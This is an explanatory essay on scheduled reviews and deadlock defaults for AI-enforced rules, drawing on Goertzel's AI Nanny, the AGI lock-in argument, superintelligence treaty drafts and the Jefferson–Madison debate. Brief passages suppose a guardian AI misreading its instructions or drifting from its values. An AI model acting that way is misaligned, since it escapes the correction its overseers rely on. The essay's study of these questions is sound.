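# Scheduled Reviews of AI-Enforced Rules and the Default When No Decision Is Reached

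## What is an AI-enforced rule, and who has proposed reviewing one on a schedule?

An AI-enforced rule is a rule whose breaches an AI system detects and stops without a human official deciding each case. Large video sites already do something similar on a smaller scale, with software that blocks uploads matching a copyrighted recording before any employee has looked at them. Some writers on advanced AI have imagined a worldwide system that watches for attempts to build a dangerous technology and prevents them for decades or much longer.

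An *AI guardian* is a hypothetical AI system with the power to enforce limits on technology across the world for a long time. A *limit* is a rule with which it forbids or restricts a technology. The argument for building one is that if a small group can soon cause destruction that once took a state, police and regulators may be too slow to stop it. The risk is that the guardian's enforcement would never lapse or pass to someone else, so a limit that made sense in its first decade could still bind people long after the reasons for it had gone. The extreme case is *lock-in*, a state in which nobody can change the rules or values, or only with very low probability.

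One remedy is a *scheduled review*, in which somebody must decide at a set time whether to keep, change or end a rule, even if nobody has asked for a review. Human institutions have long held such reviews and provide most of the evidence about them. The reviewers may fail to agree or may never meet, but the rule must still continue, change or end.

### The parts of a review clause

A review clause needs four parts. The *trigger* is the date, event or official act that starts the review. The *reviewers* are the people or bodies who decide. The *threshold* is the share of votes they need to make a decision. The *default* is what happens to the rule if they don't reach one.

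Suppose a guardian enforces a worldwide ban on desktop machines that can assemble a virus from its genetic sequence. Every 20 years, a council of 100 members reviews the ban, and it takes 60 votes either to renew or to repeal it. At the first review, 55 members want to keep the ban and 45 want to end it, so neither side has enough votes and the review ends in a *deadlock*. It also counts as a deadlock if a review never takes place because half the council boycotts it.

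Under a *lapse default*, the rule ends unless the reviewers renew it. Lawyers call a clause with this effect a sunset or reauthorization clause. The machines become legal the next morning, although most of the council wanted to keep them illegal. Under a *continuation default*, the rule stays in force unless the reviewers repeal or change it, so with the same votes the ban runs for another 20 years. If all 100 members vote, the default decides the outcome whenever between 41 and 59 of them support the ban. Within this *deadlock range*, the person who drafted the clause, perhaps decades earlier, has in effect settled the matter. A drafter can also choose something in between, such as a narrower ban or a short extension.

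Human enforcers apply a default loosely. Police can go on discouraging a practice for a while after a ban lapses, or stop enforcing a ban that nobody defends. An AI guardian would presumably apply the default exactly as written, on the day it takes effect.

### A guardian with a fixed term

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) gave an early and unusually concrete description of an AI guardian, which he developed in a journal paper the next year. The AI Nanny would be an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do the full range of human mental work. It would be cleverer than people, perhaps by as much as people are cleverer than apes. It would have access to surveillance systems across the world and control over a very large force of robots, along with robot factories, self-driving cars and home automation. It would use these to prevent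 any technology that threatened its ability to carry out its other goals, which include helping to abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of basic goods.

Goertzel proposed limiting this power through goals that the designers would program at the start. The Nanny would have strong inhibitions against modifying those goals, raising its own intelligence rapidly, or taking any action that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of it in advance. It would have to keep an open mind toward thoughtful people who suggested it was misreading its instructions. Within 200 years, it would have to hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI.

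The Nanny's end date follows from Goertzel's argument for building it. Goertzel held that nobody can in practice halt technological progress, that progress lets people do more damage with less money and skill, and that humans will be less and less able to monitor it. Goertzel also thought a Nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that would reliably bring about a good "Singularity", a runaway transformation of the world by machines smarter than people. The last premise is the value judgment that a permanent or very long constraint on new technology is undesirable. The Nanny should therefore be a temporary way to gain time. Goertzel acknowledged that the figure of 200 years was somewhat arbitrary.

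As a review clause, this design specifies little more than a date. On that date, the Nanny hands control to another AI, whose limits Goertzel leaves open, without a council meeting or a vote. If the hard problems are still unsolved after 200 years, people could launch the Nanny again, perhaps with a more sophisticated condition for stepping down. That resembles a lapse default, since the old limits continue only if somebody acts. It is less clear who would act, or how they could do so with a more intelligent machine already in charge.

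A fixed term also makes it hard to act on new information. If researchers worked out how to build a safe successor after only 20 years, Goertzel's reply is that people would wait out the other 180 in comfort, and that patience is a virtue. (The phrase "within 200 years" would seem to allow an earlier handover, but the reply assumes otherwise.) If somebody found a fatal flaw in the plan shortly after launch, when nobody could undo it, Goertzel's whole answer is "Oops." The inhibition about majorities and the duty of open-mindedness offer some relief in the meantime. But the Nanny itself would judge whether a majority would object and whether a critic had a point, and Goertzel conceded that it might misread the instruction to be open-minded, as it might its other instructions.

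### How a rule could last for millions of years

Goertzel saw no reason why a machine built to pursue certain goals should drift away from them over two centuries. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman examined the question much more closely in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They argue that AGI would make it technically feasible to keep an institution faithful to a set of values for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. The values could be a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction, one of their examples, or a whole written constitution. The council's ban on virus-making machines can serve as the text that the institution has to preserve.

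The institution first needs a way to store the ban. Drafters cannot foresee every case, so the wording alone would leave later readers unsure how to apply it. The institution could instead store minds that understand the ban, either digital emulations of human brains or purpose-built AGI systems that give mostly unambiguous judgments about new situations. These minds would be digital files. Error correction, which adds redundant information so that a computer can find and repair damaged bits, would make copying mistakes extremely unlikely even over millions or billions of years. If the institution kept copies in many places, only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could destroy them all.

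The institution also needs staff who will act on the file. Human officials have ambitions of their own, but AGI systems could do every task the institution depends on, and their makers could test them in simulated emergencies and perhaps read their reasoning directly. Staffing the institution this way assumes a solution to the alignment problem, which is how to get an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that nobody has solved this problem yet, but suspect that it could be solved with enough time and effort.

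Working systems also have to learn, and learning might shift their values, so the institution keeps checking them against the original. When a novel or high-stakes question comes up, it starts a fresh copy from the stored file, one that has had no chance to drift, and gives it only the information it needs to judge the case. The institution can also start several copies, brief them differently and have them debate the question. It can reset routine workers often and have fresher systems supervise those that need long experience. Where drift is random, it can ask many systems with slightly different histories and follow the majority. Some inputs might still make the systems behave badly or unpredictably. A sufficiently conservative institution could keep such inputs away from them and, in the extreme, halt philosophy or technological progress.

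The institution could still be attacked from outside. The argument here starts from the assumption that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. It could then spread its copies and resources over the Earth, keep energy supplies that don't depend on sunlight, and watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival institution. The only remaining threats would be alien civilizations, the eventual exhaustion of usable resources, and a physical upheaval of the whole universe.

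These claims are about what somebody could build, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say little about whether anyone would want to. They describe their claim about drift as only "more likely than not" to be true, and that part of the argument relies most on guesses about how future systems will hold their values.

*AGI and Lock-in* describes an institution that pursues its values until something outside stops it or the values themselves imply stopping. The institution can be stable against everything except the decisions of certain people, which leaves room for scheduled reviews. The stored text could include an instruction to obey the council's vote every 20 years, and the error correction and the fresh copies would then protect both the council's right to vote and the default that applies if it reaches no decision. If the drafters chose that default badly, it would apply at every review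 where the council deadlocked, with no human official who might neglect to enforce it.

### Making laws temporary on purpose

In the 2025 essay *How to Make the Future Better*, William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research group Forethought, argues that if AGI can make commitments bind indefinitely, people should write commitments that are explicitly temporary. Any major new law or institution would include a reauthorization clause requiring fresh approval after, for example, 20 years, or after a set amount of computation if calendar time seems the wrong measure.

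MacAskill's main reason for giving rules an expiry date is that he thinks people do not yet have the wisdom to know the right decision on some questions, such as what rights to give AI systems, how to use resources in space, and possibly how to govern a project to build AGI. When a rule expires, better-informed people can choose again. A second reason is that states may accept for a few years what they would refuse to accept permanently. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network, began under interim agreements, and their temporary character helped to get countries other than the United States on board. Thomas Jefferson expressed a similar view of laws when he wrote to James Madison that every law naturally expires after 19 years.

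Intelsat is better evidence for the diplomatic point than for the clause. Negotiations on definitive agreements began after five years, and those agreements came into force four years later. The satellites kept operating in the meantime because the interim terms stayed in force until they were replaced, as they would under a continuation default. If the terms had strictly lapsed at five years, the network could have lost its legal basis during the talks.

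Under the proposal, a law lapses unless it is reauthorized. MacAskill does not specify who would reauthorize laws or how many votes it would take, and warns that the essay's ideas are short sketches, many of which may turn out to be misguided or even harmful. The two leading examples, rules about AI rights and property in space, are also fairly favourable cases for the idea. If those rules expire by accident, the result may be a mess, but people can probably hold another vote. If the ban on virus-making machines lapsed by accident, with 55 of 100 council members in favour of keeping it, there might not be time for another vote.

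### What drafters have written so far

The closest existing texts are drafts that would limit AI itself, most of them aimed at superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Human inspectors, courts and, as a last resort, armies would enforce these limits, so they are not AI-enforced rules. But the drafts do specify how long a limit on a dangerous technology should last, and on the main limit all of them take the opposite position from MacAskill.

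*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025 by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains a draft pact for a coalition led by the United States and China. The pact would prohibit any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has much the same limits and a larger governing body. The Statement on Superintelligence, a one-sentence public appeal that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would not be lifted before there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that the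 work will be safe and controllable.

The American proposals come from Congress. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* outlines a September 2026 bill that would ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency is running and has clear rules in place. Earlier that year, Sanders (2026) proposed in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* to halt construction of new data centers until Congress enacts a law that protects the public from the dangers of AI.

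| Text | Duration of the limit | Scheduled review | Way out | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Unlimited | Conference every three years | Amendment by consensus of the Executive Council; a state may withdraw on 12 months' notice | Limits continue |
| *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* | Unlimited | Conference every three years | Amendment with no state voting against; withdrawal on 12 months' notice | Limits continue |
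| Statement on Superintelligence | Until scientific consensus and public buy-in | None | No procedure | Prohibition continues |
| Sanders and Casar, the ban | No end date | None in the sponsors' summary | A new act of Congress | Ban continues |
| Sanders and Casar, the pause | Until the agency has rules | None in the sponsors' summary | The agency's rules | Pause continues |
| Sanders, data centers | Until Congress passes a protective law | None in the title | That law | Moratorium continues |

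Delegates to the three-yearly conferences would assess whether the agreement is achieving its purposes, but they would not have to decide whether to keep it, so the conferences fall short of scheduled reviews. If a conference ends in disagreement, the agreement stays as it is. Changing the main articles of the MIRI draft takes consensus on an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China, so either country can keep the limits in place alone. Scher and colleagues count this as a strength because it makes the agreement resilient to short-term pressure to relax the thresholds. They suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions, including a years-long record of solving alignment problems and strong controls on misuse, and leave the exact terms open to debate.

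A state can withdraw with 12 months' notice, but withdrawing does not free it from the limit. During that year it must hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips. Afterwards, other states may still take "Protective Actions" against it, up to military strikes, if credible evidence shows it is working toward superintelligence. Scher and colleagues note that these measures go beyond what they readily found in earlier treaties.

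*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* sets different defaults for smaller decisions. The head of its proposed agency may change the limits immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless a 15-member Executive Council approves it. The council needs two-thirds of its members for a quorum, so six absences are enough to let an emergency limit expire. When a state reports a medium-sized training run, however, the run is approved if the agency does not respond within 30 days, although the agency can give notice that it needs longer. An amendment backed by the council passes if no state rejects it within 90 days. The main ban continues if no decision is made. *A Tentative Draft* seems to set each default according to which mistake would be worse.

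The proposed American ban on artificial superintelligence is the clearest example of a limit with no scheduled review. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, described it for the Associated Press as a permanent prohibition alongside a temporary pause. The sponsors' summary mentions no expiry date or scheduled review. The summary is only a page long, so the omission is weak evidence about the bill's fine print, but an act of Congress without a sunset clause stays in force until Congress repeals it. The definition of what is banned matters a great deal when the ban is permanent. The bill's definition covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objected that, by the sponsors' account, AI already in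 use has the traits the bill would ban. If that is right, the definition would need correcting almost immediately, but no scheduled review would require anyone to correct it.

The pause and the data center moratorium each end with an event instead of on a set date. If the new agency never finishes its rules, the pause never ends. The moratorium continues by default until Congress passes a protective law. This makes it a bargaining tool as well, because it gives data center builders a reason to want a law they might otherwise oppose. But Cappelletti observed in September 2026 that Congress had so far done little to rein in the AI industry.

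## Should a rule expire with the generation that made it?

The 19-year law that MacAskill cites comes from *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter about debt and death dated 6 September 1789. Jefferson was then the American minister in Paris, where the French had begun to write a constitution. He asked whether one generation has a right to bind another, a question he believed nobody had yet raised on either side of the Atlantic. Madison, who had helped to design the US Constitution and was a member of the first House of Representatives, replied on 4 February 1790 and mostly disagreed.

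### From the dead to the 19-year law

Jefferson began with a premise he thought self-evident, "that the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the right to use property and keep what it yields without owning it outright. Jefferson argued that when a landowner dies, his land goes back to society, and his children or creditors can receive it only because society has passed an inheritance law. A landowner therefore has no natural power to charge his debts to whoever holds the land next. If he did, he could spend the income of several generations during his own life, and the land would belong to the dead rather than the living.

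Jefferson then extended the argument from one landowner to a whole people. He held that a society's rights are only the sum of its members' rights, so if no member can bind his successors, all the members together can't bind theirs. A court can make an heir pay an ancestor's debts because the heir lives under the society's laws, but no court has authority over two successive generations, which Jefferson compared to two independent nations.

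A generation can still bind itself for as long as it lasts. To find out how long, Jefferson first imagined people all born on one day, who came of age together at 21 and died together 34 years later. Such a generation could borrow for 33 years in its first year of self-government, but for only four in its thirtieth. Because real people are born and die every day, he replaced this shrinking term with a constant one, under which a decision binds until a majority of the adults alive on the day it was made have died.

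Jefferson argued that laws, like debts, expire with the generation that made them. He reasoned that government deals with persons and property, and that the living are masters of both, so enforcing a constitution or statute beyond that point is "an act of force, and not of right". He wanted the French to declare void any public debt still unpaid after 19 years, which would make lenders more careful and wars harder to finance. He also wanted American copyrights and patents to run for 19 years instead of 14, partly to get people used to the number.

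Jefferson assumed that a law should lapse when a majority of the people who could vote on it have died, rather than when the last of them has. The mathematician Condorcet, whom he knew well in Paris, gave a reason in an essay of the same year. He argued that people who vote against a law have still accepted that the larger number should decide, so a majority vote can count as a kind of unanimous approval. That approval keeps its force while the people who were present for the vote remain the majority, and weakens once newcomers outnumber them. Condorcet put the limit at about 20 years if adulthood begins at 21, and 18 years if it begins at 25. In *Thomas Jefferson, James Madison, probability and constitutions*, McLean (2009) compares the two passages and finds them so similar that the two men probably worked them out together.

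### Working the calculation, and why some copies have 34 years

Jefferson took his figures from the French naturalist Buffon, whose table recorded 23,994 deaths and the age at each. He imagined a society in which 23,994 babies are born every year and live to the ages in the table. Such a society always has 617,703 members, of whom 348,417 are over 21. Half of those adults will be dead within 18 years and 8 months, which Jefferson rounded to 19 years.

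A rough check is possible without Buffon's table. Because the society never grows or shrinks, the number of adults who die each year equals the number who turn 21. The transcription titled *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* puts that number at 10,675. Half the adults is about 174,200 people, so if every adult who died had been alive on the day of the vote, half of the voters would be gone in a little over 16 years. Some of those deaths are of people who came of age after the vote, so the true figure has to be somewhat longer, and 18 years and 8 months looks about right. (The University of Chicago Press text has 18,675 people reaching 21 each year, with the 8 in brackets. That would leave the average 21-year-old fewer than 19 years to live, when Jefferson had just put it at 34.)

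In another version of the letter, in *The Correspondence of Thomas Jefferson*, every law expires after 34 years. That version includes the imaginary generation that comes of age together, but not Buffon's table or the step to a majority of adults. It is most likely an earlier draft. An average person who has just turned 21 has 34 years left to live, but a real electorate includes many people who are far older, so half of its members die much sooner. Jefferson seems to have noticed the mistake and corrected it.

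One of Jefferson's examples supports this reading. He imagined that Louis XV had borrowed money to squander, with no interest due during the term and a high annual rate due forever after. In the 19-year text the rate is 12⅝ per cent, almost exactly what a 5 per cent loan costs each year once 19 years of unpaid interest have compounded. In the 34-year text the lenders are Dutch instead of Genoese and the rate is 15 per cent, although the same calculation would give about 26. Jefferson also had time to revise the letter, since he did not send it until January 1790. Monticello's *Extract from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* lists a press copy of the letter Madison received, another press copy, and a transcript in Peter Carr's hand that Jefferson signed. Madison replied to the 19-year version.

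The corrected formula still ties how long a law lasts to how fast people die, so laws would last longer if people lived longer. Goertzel's AI Nanny, which would help to abolish involuntary death, is the extreme case. If it succeeded, most of the adults alive at its launch might never die, in which case its rules would never expire under Jefferson's formula. Condorcet's reasoning works better here, because births alone could eventually leave the original voters in a minority.

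### Why Jefferson thought a power of repeal was not enough

Jefferson denied that the power to repeal a law leaves later generations as free as they would be if the law had expired. He first answered that anyone who offers repeal as an equivalent has already conceded their right to that freedom. He then argued that repeal could be equivalent only if a majority could always get its way fairly and without obstruction, which no form of government allows. The people cannot call themselves together, their representation is unequal, and every bill has to pass various checks. Factions capture public councils, and bribes and private interests sway them. He concluded that a law with a time limit is "much more manageable than one which needs a repeal".

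This argument for a lapse default would apply just as well to a law passed last year whose makers are all still alive. If 55 members of the council in the earlier example wanted to end the ban on virus-making machines, they would lose under a continuation default and win under a lapse default.

Jefferson's examples all make expiry look attractive. They include feudal dues, hereditary offices, perpetual monopolies and land given to the church for ever, and in each a small group profits from an old law and has every reason to block its repeal. He did not ask how the same factions and checks would affect the renewal of a law that almost everybody needs.

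### Madison's reply

Madison considered this question in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, where he called the idea a great one and then sorted public acts into three classes: the constitution itself; laws containing promises the legislature cannot revoke at will, such as public debts; and ordinary laws.

Madison found it plausible in theory but dangerous in practice for a constitution to expire with the generation that made it. A government revised so often would lose the respect that comes with age, which he thought useful even to the most rational government. Each revision might also create new factions. And if a government ended on a fixed date unless society acted, the country could face an interregnum, a period with no lawful government.

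Madison also disputed the theory as it applied to debts. He argued that if nature gave the earth to the living, it gave them only the earth in its natural state. The dead made the improvements, and people who benefit from them take on an obligation they can meet only by carrying out the wishes the dead attached to them. Some debts also pay for things that matter to the unborn. Madison's examples were the cost of repelling a conquest, whose evils would last for generations, and the American debt of his own day, which he thought people had perhaps taken on mainly for posterity. Nineteen years might be too short to pay off either. He thought later generations should not owe more than they have received, and he admitted that few of the burdens nations had inherited would pass even that test.

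He had practical objections to letting ordinary laws expire, and he thought them very strong. Most property rights rest on statutes. If every statute had an end date, those rights would vanish unless the legislature renewed the statutes in time, and people who wanted to restore the old distribution of property would fight those who wanted a new one. Property would lose value as the date approached. Steady work would seem less worthwhile, and shrewd speculators would gain at everyone else's expense.

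Madison then argued that the checks and factions Jefferson listed as obstacles to repealing a bad law make it equally hard to renew a good one, so relying on renewal risks anarchy just as relying on repeal risks oppression. He was right, and this greatly weakens Jefferson's second argument as a general case for expiry. Obstruction favours whichever outcome is the default, so the choice of default depends on whether it is worse to keep a bad law or to lose a good one.

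Madison's gravest warnings, though, concern all laws expiring at once. The lapse of one statute does not abolish property or leave a country without a government. Madison allowed that the principle could be useful in particular cases, and said he would be pleased to see the United States adopt it as a curb on unjust burdens, but he had little hope of that. A guardian's ban on a single technology would be a particular case, although by Madison's reasoning it might also resemble a war against a conqueror, which the living pay for and later generations benefit from.

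### Does silence count as consent when repeal is hard?

Madison used tacit assent to explain why laws that don't expire bind people who never voted for them. In his view, people accept established laws unless they explicitly object. He granted that this doctrine could be dangerous, but thought wise institutions could limit the danger more easily than they could fix the problems caused by having every law expire.

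He also argued that Jefferson himself needed the doctrine of tacit assent, because his formula depends on majorities. The law of nature does not give a majority the right to bind a minority. People agreed to majority rule because it was convenient, and before that every decision needed unanimity. Someone who comes of age later has never expressly agreed to it. Without tacit assent, society would need either a unanimous vote on every law each time it gained a new member, or an express promise from each newcomer to obey the majority. This is the best argument in the reply, because Jefferson can't reject all inherited consent and still say that 51 percent of the living may make law for the other 49.

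Tacit assent is much weaker, however, when a rule is hard to repeal. Silence is evidence of agreement if speaking up is easy and could change something. A person who knows repeal is hopeless may stay silent for that reason alone. Conner (2025), in *Jefferson and Madison Letters*, observes that the US Constitution has proved resilient, as Madison wished. But a constitution's long survival doesn't show whether people approve of it or find it too hard to amend.

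A deadlocked review is even harder for Madison to justify. If 59 council members vote to end the ban, one short of the 60 required, it continues despite the recorded objection of a majority. Madison inferred assent only where no positive dissent appears, and these votes are positive dissent. He could reply that the members accepted the 60-vote threshold, since he allowed that a constitution might require more than a bare majority. But newcomers accepted the threshold only by silence too, and changing it may also take 60 votes. For silence to count as assent, people must realistically have been able to change the ban, the threshold, or some rule behind them.

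Another possible sign of consent is that people stay in a country when they could leave. David Hume mocked this idea in the eighteenth century, arguing that most people have nowhere else to go. *How to be a Libertarian without being Inegalitarian* (Otsuka, 2006) describes a political philosophy inspired by John Locke and intended to reclaim him from the libertarian right. According to *Libertarianism without inequality (6)* (2004), on the academic blog Crooked Timber, Otsuka holds that a government has legitimate authority if, and only if, the people under it have given free and informed consent. That is a demanding standard for an old law. Another essay on the blog, *If the past is another country, how about a declaration of independence?* (2004), reports that Otsuka thinks residence can amount to binding consent only after some fairly radical egalitarian steps. He therefore treats the intergenerational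 problem as a reason to change how people come to own property.

Under a worldwide guardian, nobody could escape the ban by emigrating, however equally people owned the land. In *Les générations, le fleuve et l'océan*, Gosseries (2015) discusses Jefferson's comparison of generations with nations. One of the differences he examines is that people cannot travel to a time outside their own lives, whereas a dissatisfied citizen may at least hope that another nation will admit him.

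A regular vote would make silence stronger evidence of consent, because people would know when they could object and that somebody had to count their objections. The number of votes needed for a change still matters. *Constitutional Handcuffs* (Albert, 2017) ranks constitutional protections from provisional to permanent, and Madison's inference from silence to consent becomes less believable the closer a protection is to permanent.

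### Jefferson's weaker demand of 1816

Jefferson returned to the subject at 73, after Samuel Kercheval asked him to support a convention to rewrite Virginia's constitution. He gave his support privately. *Letter to Samuel Kercheval* (1816) states its premises as bluntly as before: the dead "are nothing; and nothing cannot own something", and a new majority replaces the old after about 19 years.

Jefferson's later conclusion is milder. He asked that the constitution provide for "its revision at stated periods", where he had earlier written that it expires. Every 19 or 20 years, people would have a solemn opportunity to adapt it to their circumstances and hand it on "with periodical repairs". He added that he did not favour frequent and untried changes, and that people should tolerate moderate imperfections because they learn to work around them. But he compared keeping an old constitution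 unaltered to making a man wear the coat that fitted him as a boy.

Jefferson kept the scheduled review but no longer had the constitution lapse by default. He never wrote what should happen if the revisers failed to agree, but a document that people repair and pass on presumably stays in force meanwhile, which would avoid the interregnum Madison feared. The constitution would also summon the people to revise it, which addresses one of Jefferson's complaints from 1789, that they cannot assemble themselves. The plan does not address faction, bribery or unequal representation once they have met.

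The weaker demand, for a right to reconsider, fits poorly with the argument for it. If the dead have no power to bind anyone, a constitution should lose its authority in year 19 whether or not a convention has found something better. A right to reconsider is enough only if people also accept some version of Madison's tacit assent. Jefferson never said that he accepted it, but his stated periods make most sense as a way of asking people whether they accept the constitution, so that their assent is less of a fiction. Several US states later wrote regular votes of this kind into their constitutions. Virginia's legislators resisted even a single convention until 1829, three years after Jefferson's death.

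### Binding oneself and binding one's successors

Jefferson's formula works less well for people whose lives overlap than for generations that arrive and leave together. Someone who turns 21 the year after a vote lives under the result until nearly 40 without having had a say. Shorter terms reduce this problem but don't remove it, because people come of age every day.

In *Sovereignty across living generations* (2025), the philosopher Axel Gosseries replies to Alessandro Ferrara, who regards a people as one body stretching across generations, with the living as only a part of it. On Ferrara's view, the living owe some deference to what earlier members decided. Gosseries defends the rival view that each generation inherits a constitution much as a buyer takes over a used car, and is free to do as it likes with it.

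His first reason is that a later decision replaces an earlier one. A patient who rewrites her instructions for medical care cancels the old ones, and a people that changes its mind does the same, even if everyone who voted the first time is still alive. His second reason is that people should have power over decisions in proportion to how much those decisions affect them. If nothing done today can affect the dead, they should have no vote in today's decisions.

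Under the principle of the last word, the present majority may change a rule whenever it likes, regardless of who has died, so overlapping generations can be handled without a mortality table. But the principle gives no reason for a rule to end by itself after 19 years. It supports easy repeal at least as well as it supports a lapse default.

Ferrara objects that six generations in a row might each overturn the basic structure of government, replacing a presidency with a parliamentary system or two chambers with one, and that Gosseries could find nothing illegitimate in it. Gosseries agrees, and thinks the only problem is that constant upheaval is costly and frightens off investors, as Madison had warned. He also points to the opposite possibility, that generation after generation keeps an inefficient and perhaps unfair system because an unwise first generation set it up. He still thinks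 people should follow the amendment rules they inherit, but for the sake of predictability and peaceful change, not because they owe it to the dead. A rule justified only by stability can stop being binding once keeping it does more harm than the upheaval of breaking it.

Some inherited rules exist to protect the people who inherit them. In *Constitutions and Future Generations* (2008), Gosseries calls constitutions a double-edged sword. The constitutions of Japan, Norway and Bolivia mention the interests or rights of future people, but every hurdle to amendment limits those people's freedom to decide by simple majority. In *The intergenerational case for constitutional rigidity* (2014), Gosseries distinguishes the rigidity people impose on themselves from the rigidity they impose on their successors, and asks how far concern for later generations can justify such rigidity.

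People may have good reasons to bind themselves. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the social theorist Jon Elster made this the standard picture of precommitment, in which a person who expects to be weak later removes an option now. Stephen Holmes applied the idea to constitutional theory in his 1988 essay *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, which discusses Jefferson and Madison. Holmes argued that inherited rules also give people abilities they would otherwise lack. A parliament can't vote until somebody has settled who sits in it and how to count the votes, and a generation that had to settle this again would have less energy for governing.

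The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron attacked the comparison with Ulysses in *Law and Disagreement* (1999). Ulysses knew beforehand that the song would cloud his judgment, but citizens who want to change a constitutional rule are usually thinking clearly. They disagree in good faith about what is right, as the people who wrote the rule did, so nobody is entitled to treat the later majority as if its judgment were clouded. Elster came to share part of this doubt, acknowledging in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) that constitution-makers are often trying to bind other people.

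Both pictures could fit the same ban at different times. If a government wants virus-making machines in the middle of a war, the ban is working as intended, like the ropes that held Ulysses. If biologists find after 40 years that new vaccines have made the machines harmless, those who want to lift the ban are acting on new knowledge. The ropes were also temporary, since Ulysses' sailors untied him once the ship had passed the island.

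### Agreements that have to come early

Fin Moorhouse, a researcher at Forethought, argues that later people sometimes lose something when their predecessors leave a question open, contrary to what Jefferson assumed. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) uses insurance as an example. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a contract only while nobody knows whether lightning will strike the house. Some agreements about the world after AGI have the same structure, so people must make them early or not at all.

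Moorhouse's main example is a deal between the United States and China before an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI speeds up its own improvement and much else. Each country controls 10 units of resources and has an even chance of gaining a decisive lead. The winner would end up with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. Suppose each country values every tenfold increase equally. The gamble is then worth only as much as a guaranteed 100 units, because 100 is two tenfold steps above 1 and two below 10,000. An even split would give each country 5,000, so both would prefer the split until one put its chance of winning above about 92 per cent. The joint gain from a deal shrinks as the winner becomes easier to predict.

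An expiry clause could ruin such a deal. Moorhouse considers an agreement that covers only the next 20 years, with a promise to renegotiate near the end. Such an agreement limits the damage from a mistake and may be easier to sign. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories did not know what the continent's resources would be worth. But whichever country is stronger when the term ends can demand better terms, which undoes much of the benefit of bargaining early. As the date approaches, both countries may race for the stronger position, and the deal could collapse before it expires.

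This is a serious objection to putting an end date on everything. It applies to agreements that divide gains and losses, but much less to a ban meant to keep everyone safe, which gives the signatories nothing to divide. The numbers also depend on how sharply each country's desire for resources declines, and Moorhouse is only "more hopeful than not" that anyone could enforce a deal on this scale.

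Moorhouse takes seriously the risk of deciding too soon. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth, and most people, who were short of money and new to share markets, sold theirs almost at once for very little. One safeguard would limit how much of their future resources people can commit, perhaps to 10 per cent. Another would let a court or a trusted AI void a deal if one side had badly misjudged it given what it could have known at the time, but not just because that side lost the bet. Reviewers at a scheduled review could likewise consider whether the original reasoning was sound, rather than who would now do better without the deal.

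The signatories' children are a harder case. Moorhouse defends the deal by arguing that everyone who signs improves their prospects as they see them. People who come of age after the race has ended never faced uncertainty about its outcome, and in one of the two countries they would inherit a promise to give up what their side could have taken. Jefferson's objection applies fully to them unless the deal has benefited them at least as much as it burdens them, which was Madison's test for an inherited debt. Avoiding a war might be a large benefit.

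## What happened in the US states that must ask voters about a constitutional convention?

Fourteen US states hold regular votes much like the ones Jefferson wanted in 1816. Every 10, 16 or 20 years, their officials must ask voters whether to call a constitutional convention, an assembly that drafts changes to the state constitution or writes a new one. The vote is due even if the legislature would rather avoid it. These votes are scheduled reviews with a continuation default, and New Hampshire has held them since 1800. Voters last approved a convention this way in 1984.

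### How the vote works

J. H. Snider explains in *The Development of the Periodic State Constitutional Convention Referendum Since America’s Founding* (2025) that voters get up to three votes. They first decide whether to call a convention, then elect its delegates, and finally approve or reject what the delegates propose.

Michigan voters decided in November 2026 whether to call a constitutional convention. If they had said yes, they would have elected 148 delegates, one for each seat in the state House and Senate, at a special election in May (Lupher, *Should Michigan voters call a constitutional convention in 2026*). The delegates' draft would then have needed the voters' approval. If voters had rejected it, the old constitution would have stayed in effect (WCMU, 2026).

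Every step therefore has a continuation default. The existing constitution stays in force if voters refuse a convention, if the delegates cannot agree on a draft, or if voters reject the draft, so the interregnum that worried Madison cannot arise. Michigan voted no and keeps its 1963 constitution, and its voters will face the question again in 2042.

The threshold is usually easy to understand as well. Michigan Public's *The Mids* (2026) describes rules that let a majority of voters call a convention. If people who skip the question aren't counted, the vote can deadlock only in an exact tie. The 100-member council in the earlier example, which needed 60 votes to do anything, would deadlock far more often.

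### From compulsory conventions to a compulsory question

Some of the earliest American constitutions went further and required the convention itself. New Hampshire's 1784 constitution required one after seven years. Georgia's 1789 constitution required one in 1795, and the delegates who met that year scheduled another for 1798. In Pennsylvania and Vermont, a "council of censors" met every seven years and could call a convention if it thought one was needed. Pennsylvania soon abolished its council, but Vermont's called ten conventions between 1786 and 1870.

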